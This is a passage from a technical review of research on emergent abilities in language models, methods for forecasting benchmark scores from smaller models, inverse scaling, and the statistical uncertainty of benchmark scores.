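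Wei's team had already warned that exact match may hide small gains as they accumulate, so they rescored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the overlap between an answer and a reference text. The jumps remained. Schaeffer's group replied with simulations in which BLEU and one version of ROUGE drop sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. A metric can therefore give partial credit without being proportional to the number of errors.

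### Replies

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei objects that the smooth metric measures the wrong thing, because for abilities like arithmetic only the right answer matters. A user who needs a sum gains little from a model that gets most of the digits right. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, adds that Schaeffer's paper gives no way to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Neither objection refutes the p^L argument, but both limit its use, because a forecaster who cares about exact success has to convert the smooth quantity back into one that jumps.

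In an empirical reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against training loss instead of size and found that models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same score on each task. Scores improved from the start on eight datasets. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

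Du's team repeated the analysis of the two exams with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. This contradicts Schaeffer's result for LaMDA, and the two groups disagree about how to read a Brier score. On a four-option exam where each letter is equally often correct, a model that always puts all its probability on A has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75 (lower is better). A model that moved from the first behavior to the second would seem to improve steadily without having learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as improvement. They applied the same standard to Schaeffer's LaMDA curves and, assuming a particular normalization of the scores, concluded that only the largest model beat guessing.

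A related problem affects loss on the correct answer, which some researchers use as a smooth substitute for accuracy. On three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, Wei and colleagues found that average loss fell for both correct and incorrect options as scale increased, and that the two separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. The smooth decline before that point may show only that the model is learning to avoid extreme probabilities.

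The threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du's models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens. The evidence for a real threshold is stronger on the exams, where the p^L argument cannot explain the flat start. That argument could explain the flat start on the mathematics problems, because the team scored them by exact match after several steps of reasoning and did not report continuous metrics for them.

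### Measuring success rates below one in a thousand

If the flat stretch consists of tiny success rates, a more sensitive test should reveal them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced such a test, PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. It samples answers to the same question until a fixed number r, usually one or two, have passed, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples. With a limit of 100,000 samples per question, it can detect success rates of about 1 in 100,000.

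The researchers trained two series of models from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller models to predict the score of the largest. Their formula follows from the same reasoning as p^L. If the loss on every token of the answer falls as a power of the parameter count N, with the same exponent and no floor, the success rate is P = exp(−c·N^(−α)), and log(−log P) is a straight line in log N. They fitted this line to the average score on each test and also, using the loss on correct answers, to each question separately.

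| Task (model series) | Actual success rate, 2.4 billion parameters | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming (1) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, programming (2) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract reports the best of these results, a deviation of 0.05% on HumanEval. The question-by-question prediction for Emoji Movie, in which models guess a film from emoji, was 19% too high. Still, Emoji Movie is on Wei's list of emergent abilities, and a model with a success rate of 0.26% would score zero on a 100-question test more than 75% of the time. Predicting a rate this low to within 20% is progress. The extrapolation is short, though, because the target model is only 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit, which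 had 1.5 billion parameters.

Better resolution did not make every task predictable. Hu's group also examined eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows, so extrapolating from the small models would have underestimated the large ones. Wei's team had classed this group of tasks as smoothly improving, so performance that appears to improve gradually can still be hard to extrapolate. Each test had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

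One popular explanation for sudden gains, that hard tasks consist of many steps, predicts growth below the formula, not above it. If some steps improve faster than others, the slowest to improve eventually limits performance on the whole task. Hu's team suggest instead that a model may contain several internal ways of solving a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over once the model is large enough. A formula with two such mechanisms fits better, but it also has more parameters, and the team call their own check of the idea superficial. PassUntil works only on tasks that a model can't pass by guessing, so it can't measure progress during the flat start on MMLU, where a model gets a quarter of the questions right by luck.

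### Finetuning as an early signal

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a method that also works for multiple-choice tests. Finetuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. A finetuned model begins to beat guessing at a higher loss, and so at a weaker level, than a model that is only given a few examples in its prompt. More finetuning data raises this threshold loss further. A forecaster can therefore measure the threshold for several amounts of data and extrapolate back to almost none.

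In their formula the score is A·max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is now the training loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. They let E vary with the number of finetuning examples D as k·(log D)^a + C, fitted all the constants together, and then calculated E for the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The snapshots they used for the fit came from the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, when it scored at or very near the level of guessing on all four test tasks. They used models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to find the loss at which improvement actually began.

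All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the actual values. The researchers then withheld the later snapshots to see how early the method would have worked. It gave a warning 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K, but only about twice ahead on the other two tasks, which test common sense and grammar. On GSM8K the method succeeded early, then narrowly failed, then succeeded again, which suggests that noise affects these lead times.

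A tolerance of 0.1 nats is large compared with a fourfold lead. When the same team applied the method to LLaMA 2, they predicted that success on a hard programming benchmark would begin 0.15 nats beyond the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that this would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no LLaMA 2 model of that size to check the forecast. Still, when every existing model scores no better than chance on a test, a line through the scores is flat, so even a rough estimate of where success begins is more informative.

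### Two models of the same size

All of these curves rest on the assumption that a second training run of the same size would have given about the same score. Forecasters seldom have the money to check this, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) did so in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using models small enough to train hundreds of times. Each run started from a different random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between.

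The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a curve with one run per size can still jump. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing failure followed by success, which looks like emergence, and a 9% chance of seeing the reverse. Zhao's team found both jumps and nearly straight lines among their own curves, which differed only in the seed.

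Their results fit neither side of the dispute exactly. The two clusters remained when performance was measured by loss, which is continuous, so exact-match scoring had not created them. Models with a single layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were, so there was also a true minimum size. But that minimum was well below the size at which a typical run succeeded, and a researcher with one run per size would have put the threshold too high.

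To test language models, the group replaced the top layer of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models, with random values and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the half-billion-parameter version split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% because it failed to produce valid answers and the other scoring 25% or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around or above 25%. The experiment does not show how much full-sized runs vary, because resetting one layer is only a low-compute approximation of training from scratch and the split reflects answer format more than knowledge. It does suggest that a forecast for a new ability should give both the probability that the next model acquires it and the score if it does.

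### What the dispute settled

The two groups disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei's team reported that on all six BIG-bench tasks they examined, loss improved at model sizes where accuracy was still flat. Schaeffer's group did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported cases were products of the analysis. Given their rescoring of GPT-3, a sudden rise in exact match on a short test is not good evidence that the model itself changed suddenly. Abilities also do not appear at a fixed model size. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat guessing while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

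Some tasks stay at chance even under continuous metrics, and it is still unclear why. Zhao's experiment suggests that the multiple-choice format is the cause, since a model must learn the format before its knowledge can improve its score. That would also explain why a little finetuning helps so much. But Du's team note that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and they attribute the difference to difficulty. Even if the thresholds are real, nobody has shown how to locate one from ordinary scores before some model has crossed it. The best early-warning method so far works about four times ahead in compute.

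### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On some tasks, scores initially fall as models get larger, a pattern called inverse scaling. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, was an early case. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat falsehoods than smaller ones, but the 280-billion-parameter Gopher later scored more than 20% above chance on a multiple-choice version.

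The Inverse Scaling Prize, described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), offered prizes of $5,000 to $100,000 for finding more tasks on which larger models did worse. Entrants had to submit a dataset and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) then tested eleven of the prize tasks on larger models, and scores on six of them rose again. Extending the downward trends would have predicted the wrong direction for more than half of the tasks. The contest made such reversals more likely, because entrants looked for tasks on which scores fell over one particular range of models. When the prompt included one solved example, the trends on all the tasks became U-shaped or flat.

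Variation between random seeds can also produce a temporary decline. On a counting task, Zhao's team found ranges of model size in which average accuracy fell as models grew. It fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while average accuracy among the successful runs kept rising.

Not every decline has reversed. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) finds that whether language models' forecasts improve with capability depends on the scoring rule. More capable models did better under the Brier score, but the same outputs scored worse with capability under the continuous ranked probability score, which grades the whole probability distribution a forecaster gives for a number. The paper attributes the decline to overcommitment and finds that it persists in frontier models.

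## Predicting task scores from smaller models, 2023 to 2025

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it, and they can't learn this from a forecast of its loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt to forecast a task score. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its success on HumanEval, a set of problems that each require writing a short Python function. OpenAI based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

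OpenAI fitted the formula

−mean(log P) = α·C^(−k).

P is a model's pass rate on one problem (the share of its attempts that succeed), and the mean is taken over a group of problems. C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Hu's team later fitted nearly the same curve to much smaller models, using parameter count instead of compute.

A modest error in the exponent k can change a forecast a great deal when extrapolating to a model with far more compute. Suppose a small model has a pass rate of 5% on every problem in a group, so that −log P is 3.0. If k is 0.20, a thousand times more compute divides −log P by four, and the pass rate rises to 47%. If k is 0.15 or 0.25, the pass rate rises to 35% or 59%.

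Averaging logarithms gives hard problems extra weight. Pass rates of 1% and 100% on two problems count the same as 10% on both. The 67% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on HumanEval is an ordinary average, so a correct forecast from this formula doesn't directly give that score.

The logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. The report charts the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. It describes the other forecasts as almost as good, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

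Registering the predictions in advance makes them stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But a forecast would have been most informative on the 15 excluded problems, because the smaller models almost never solved them. OpenAI showed that performance can be extrapolated a long way when small models already succeed occasionally, but it remains unclear what happens when their success rate is too low to measure.

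The GPT-4 Technical Report also gives an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### From compute to loss, then from loss to score

OpenAI predicted pass rate directly from compute. Much of the later work first predicts the large model's loss using a power law with a floor, then uses a second curve to convert that loss into a score. This approach is appealing because loss is easy to extrapolate and, as Du's team found, models of different sizes with the same loss tend to get similar scores.

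The second curve is usually a sigmoid or an exponential. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, use

Err = ε − a·e^(−γL).

Err is the share of wrong answers, L is the loss, ε is the error rate that a model approaches as its loss rises, and a and γ are constants. Since e^L is the perplexity, another common measure of how well a model predicts text, the formula is a power law in perplexity.

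Errors from the two steps compound. An error in the predicted loss puts the forecast at the wrong point on the curve that converts loss to accuracy, and that curve may itself be wrong. The steeper the curve, the more an error in loss changes the predicted accuracy. Suppose the large model's loss will be 2.5 and the forecast misses it by 0.7%, or a little under 0.02 nats. If accuracy follows a sigmoid and climbs from 27% to 73% as loss falls by 0.2 nats, the predicted accuracy will be off by about 4 percentage points at the midpoint. If the same climb takes 2 nats, it will be off by less than half a point. The forecast also has to extend the curve to losses lower than any in the data used to fit it, where the curve's ceiling may be uncertain.

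Gadre's team trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text datasets. For each forecast, they fitted the four constants of the loss law to five small models, and the three constants of the second curve to the same five plus a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as those six combined. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the actual error rate, for four single tasks and for an average over 17 tasks.

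| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBook QA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

The best result, a prediction error of 0.05%, is partly luck. If the actual error rate were 50%, the forecast would be off by 0.025 percentage points, far less than the chance error in most test scores. The forecast was also fragile, since removing the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the second fit raised the prediction error from 0.05% to 10.64%. For a different target, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the prediction error was 3.6%.

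Gadre's team chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model of 154 million parameters had beaten guessing by 10 points or more. This rule is fair because a forecaster could have applied it in advance, but like OpenAI's exclusions, it limits the result to tasks that small models can partly do. The team reports that including tasks near chance, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results.

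A related method, the model ladder, uses the loss on a task's correct answers instead of general loss and has been tested on larger models. Its developers trained a set of small models, the "ladder", with about 1% of the compute used for their two target models. One target had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens of text, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. They took roughly 30 and 70 times the compute of Gadre's largest model. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predicted accuracy of both targets was within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On four others the average error was 6.9 points, often because scores on those tasks were more variable. Using fewer ladder models tended to make the predictions worse.

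### Why averages extrapolate better

Average scores are also easier to predict than single-task scores in published models that weren't trained to study prediction. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), a study for the research group Epoch AI, David Owen collected results from eleven model architectures spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. He set aside the strongest models, fitted simple curves such as sigmoids to the rest, and compared the extrapolations with the strongest models' actual scores. When extrapolating one order of magnitude in compute, the predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points on the combined score for BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, and by an average of 18 points on individual BIG-bench tasks.

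Average scores are easier to predict partly because errors on individual tasks cancel out. If the errors on 20 tasks were independent and typically 18 points each, the error of their average would be about 18/√20, or 4 points. The actual error of 6 points suggests that tasks share some of their errors, although the 18-point and 6-point figures do not cover the same tasks. Averaging also smooths sudden rises. A task that jumps by 60 points adds only 3 points to an average over 20 tasks, and if different tasks jump at different scales, their average climbs steadily.

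The smooth average can follow its forecast closely even if a particular ability, such as writing malicious software, emerges much earlier or later than expected.

### Forecasts from models that already exist

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models of increasing size, and most public model families come in only three to five sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead pooled 77 public models from 21 families. Because some families perform better than others at the same compute, the researchers used the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks, rather than compute, to build a common axis.

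They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores along which the models differ most. The first such sum, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. Within each family with comparable training, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. To predict the score on some other task, Ruan's team fitted

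logit(score) = w·S + b,

where S holds a model's three components, w their weights and b a constant.

They fitted this curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On four BIG-bench tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, scores followed a smooth sigmoid, and the predictions were much better than those based on compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to lower the compute limit for the fitting set to a quarter of its original value, because too many models in the set already had nearly perfect scores. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The curves predicted these models' scores accurately too.

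The study also uses the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. This evidence is more limited because the only held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

Ruan and colleagues solve a narrower problem than OpenAI did. Their formula needs the new model's scores on the eight benchmarks, so someone has to train and test the model first. The formula then predicts the model's results on tests that nobody has run on it yet, which is useful when those tests are expensive. A forecast for a model that doesn't exist would first have to extrapolate S from compute within one family, which brings back the first-step error. In a July 2024 revision, the researchers stressed that their predictions rest on benchmark scores, not compute. They also note that they don't account for test questions that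 leaked into the training text.

### Are most tasks unpredictable?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the results of Gadre's team task by task. They call a task predictable if its score lies close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential above. By that standard, 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. They sorted the other 28 into tasks whose scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or suddenly improved (which they call breakthrough scaling).

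The abstract's "39% of the time" is a success rate for 46 tasks from one set of models, not for the research literature as a whole. Even if one treats those tasks as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 53%.

The criterion is too strict in counting breakthrough tasks as failures, because a sigmoid describes them better than a line does and many two-step forecasts use a sigmoid. Lourie and colleagues reply that a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate. That is right if no model has yet reached the steep part of the curve, but once several have, the curve may be usable. The count of failures doesn't separate these two cases.

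In another respect it is too lenient, because it measures how closely a curve fits the scores, whereas a forecaster needs to know how far a curve fitted to small models misses a large model's score. A close fit can extrapolate badly, as happened with the loss laws. Conversely, a forecaster might still predict scores to within a few points on a noisy task that Lourie's team count as a failure.

None of the models tested had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and on 29 of the 46 tasks no model of 154 million parameters had beaten guessing by 10 points. A task with no trend in this range may be too hard for all these models. Gadre's team had said that single tasks were difficult to predict, and had claimed success only for averages. The 39% is therefore best read as a reason not to assume that a particular task will follow a simple curve, and it does not measure how often two-step forecasts fail.

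The paper's results are more troubling for forecasters when the set-up changes. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so models trained on different collections must be compared on a common validation text. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama lie on the same curve when the validation text is also C4. When the validation text is code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appear much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the validation text reverses which training collection seems better.

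One likely reason for the reversal is that C4 is filtered English text, so models trained on it predict code badly. A C4 model that matches a RedPajama model's loss on code is probably better at English. The reversal is therefore a serious problem for anyone using these curves to choose training data. Extrapolating from a single training recipe, with the same validation text throughout, largely avoids it.

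Lourie's team then compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second group's experiments, and showed three whose trends differed between the two. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the second set, where the questions had more answer options. MMLU scores improved in both, but with different shapes and amounts of noise. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second set because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Results on another task differed because the software that Gadre's team used contained wrong answer labels, and Lourie's team left that task out of their analysis. Such differences make it risky to borrow a curve from someone else's experiments, but a forecaster can find and fix some of the causes, such as the narrow range of losses.

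### The probability of the wrong options

Multiple-choice scores are much less regular than loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to the way testers compute accuracy. Using five model families and individual questions from twelve benchmarks, the paper measures how strongly the result at each stage of the calculation correlates with training compute.

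The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. At this stage, about 90% of questions on ARC Challenge, a school science test, had a correlation above 0.75. Turning the logarithm back into a probability preserves the order of the models, so rank correlations stay the same. The next stage divides the correct option's probability by the total for all the options offered, after which only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. The last stage gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability and zero otherwise, which weakened the correlation further.

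Multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict than loss on the correct answer because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the correct option on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other three get 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 60%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so forecasting accuracy also requires forecasting the probability of the strongest wrong option.

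Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these fluctuations need not cancel over a whole test. For example, a model might give the correct option a probability of 30% on each of three questions. If the strongest wrong options get 10%, 40% and 40%, the model answers one question correctly. If they get 25%, 25% and 40%, it answers two. Accuracy doubles even though the average probability of the strongest wrong option is 30% in both cases. A forecaster who wants to derive accuracy from these probabilities therefore has to work question by question.

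This argument is consistent with Owen's finding that average scores extrapolate fairly well. It shows that accuracy can't be calculated from average probabilities, but accuracy may still follow a smooth curve that a forecaster can fit directly. The model ladder predicted accuracy this way to within 2 points on four multiple-choice tasks.

The finding weakens a remedy from the dispute over emergence, because a smoother metric can still be hard to predict. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, as Schaeffer and colleagues did in 2023, can make a jump disappear, but the Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. Its correlation with compute was about the same as that of the normalized probability from which it is calculated, or slightly weaker.

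Wrong options explain at most part of the error in predicting task scores. HumanEval has none, because the model writes its own answer, and this may have helped OpenAI's forecast. In Gadre's results, the largest errors were on HellaSwag and some of the smallest were on OpenBook QA, though both are multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer's team suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question. There is some hope for this, because they found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with compute. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the team left open whether such fits would extrapolate.

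### Answers from 2026

Simple curves often fail, and several papers from 2026 try to supply the missing information. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to the questions of a hard benchmark, so that small models that would otherwise score zero answer some correctly. It then fits accuracy as a joint function of compute and the amount of help, and uses the fit to predict accuracy without help. A curve fitted only to the same models' scores without hints overestimated the accuracy of larger models. The idea resembles Snell's use of finetuning.

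*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a chosen formula to extend a model's accuracy curve. The network is trained on the records of many public models, and it predicts from the model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, and it also worked for model families and tasks absent from its training. The comparison supports the view that no single family of curves suits all tasks. However, the network needs the early part of a model's accuracy curve, so it is less useful when every score so far is at chance.

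Others question how irregular the relation is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls task forecasts substantially noisier than loss forecasts, but cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute when the training set-up stayed the same. This agrees with Lourie's finding that changing the set-up alters the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) holds that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted what those would be. If so, the main difficulty is working out the shape of the second curve, and models at the same point on it should differ little.

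*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites contrary evidence that models with nearly identical loss can have substantially different task scores. It also notes that earlier forecasting methods had not been tested on hard reasoning benchmarks such as graduate-level science questions and olympiad programming. Gadre's team and the ladder's developers reported small errors on easier tests, where small models already score above chance.

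## How uncertain one benchmark score is, 2024 to 2025

The best forecasts of single task scores have come within 2 percentage points of the actual score. But scores are only estimates of what a model can do, and on a test of a few hundred questions their random error is often larger than 2 points. A score depends on which questions the testers happened to choose, randomness in the model's answers, the random seed used in training, the prompt and tools, and mistakes in the answer key.

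### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others. Each answer scores 1 or 0 and has variance p(1 − p). The total over n questions has n times that variance, and dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 7 points on either side of the score. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

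Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, because testers usually care about a skill and not about these particular 200 questions. The variance of the score then has two parts:

(Var(x) + E[σ²])/n.

Here x is the model's chance of getting a question right, which differs between questions, and σ² is the variance of its answers to one question. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, which add up to the same 0.25 as before. Asking every question four times and averaging the answers cuts the second term to a quarter, and the standard error on 200 questions falls from 3.5 to 2.5 points. More repetition can't reduce it below 2.0 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

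*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary because of randomness in the answers. It tested twelve coding-agent set-ups, running each ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. The best and worst of the ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the set-up. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next token, because the computation is not perfectly repeatable. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for that score, so random answers account for about half the variance. The other half comes from the choice of tasks and can't be measured by rerunning the same ones.

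Detecting small improvements therefore takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason's team, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Scores on smaller tests vary much more. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that competition mathematics scores varied by 5 to 15 points between random seeds, with the most variation on two tests that had only 30 and 40 problems.

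### Errors that the formula leaves out

The training seed adds further variation, as in Zhao's experiments. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measured this variation across ten training runs that differed only in the seed.

Scores also depend on how testers word the questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that rewording prompts without changing their meaning can substantially alter both scores and the ranking of models. For agents, the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks, and the same model's pass rate differed by up to 8 points between scaffolds. Some of that difference may be chance, since a single pass rate near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 points. But Epoch AI also found that scaffolds have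 a huge effect on agent benchmarks. A series of published scores often mixes results from different scaffolds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the results it took from outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for every model.

Wrong answer keys can lower scores by more than all of this. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and the scores of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points on average. Errors can also raise scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, are broken, yet the top score had reached 80.3%. This is possible because some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to reject incomplete solutions.

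### Related questions

A reading test may ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss more than one of them. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one group, and s̄ is the overall average. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the ordinary standard error on DROP was 0.44 points and the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times as large.

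If each group has m questions and any two questions in a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 200 questions in the first example came from 40 passages, with five questions each and a correlation of 0.5. The factor is 3, so the standard error rises from 3.5 to 6.1 points, and the test is only as precise as one with 67 unrelated questions.

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time. A bootstrap that resampled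 whole templates raised this to 85%, which was still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Using earlier results on other questions to estimate the correlation between problems from the same template, and widening the intervals accordingly, brought coverage close to 95%.

### Two models on the same questions

If models A and B each have a standard error of 3.5 points and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 5.0 points. But models usually take the same test and tend to find the same questions hard. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts the shared part:

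SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ·SE_A·SE_B,

where ρ is now the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Take an invented test of 200 questions on which A scores 50% and B scores 58%:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 83 | 17 |
| A wrong | 33 | 67 |

The correlation is 0.5, so pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 5.0 to 3.5 points. B's lead of 8 points is 1.6 standard errors without pairing, which could easily be luck, but 2.3 with pairing. Only the 50 questions on which the models disagree affect the estimated lead.

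This correlation is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang calculates that a difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers to each question. Few forecasters can use these methods, because they require results for each question and leaderboards often publish only totals.

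### When the usual interval fails

All the 95% intervals so far extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many tests of advanced abilities have too few questions for this approximation. If a model succeeds in five tries out of five, its estimated p is 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%.

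The error comes from putting the observed score into p(1 − p). The Wilson interval instead contains every true success rate θ that satisfies

|p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96·√(θ(1 − θ)/n),

where p̂ is the observed score. With p̂ = 1 and n = 5, the lowest such θ is 1/(1 + 1.96²/5), or 57%. The interval therefore runs from 57% to 100%.

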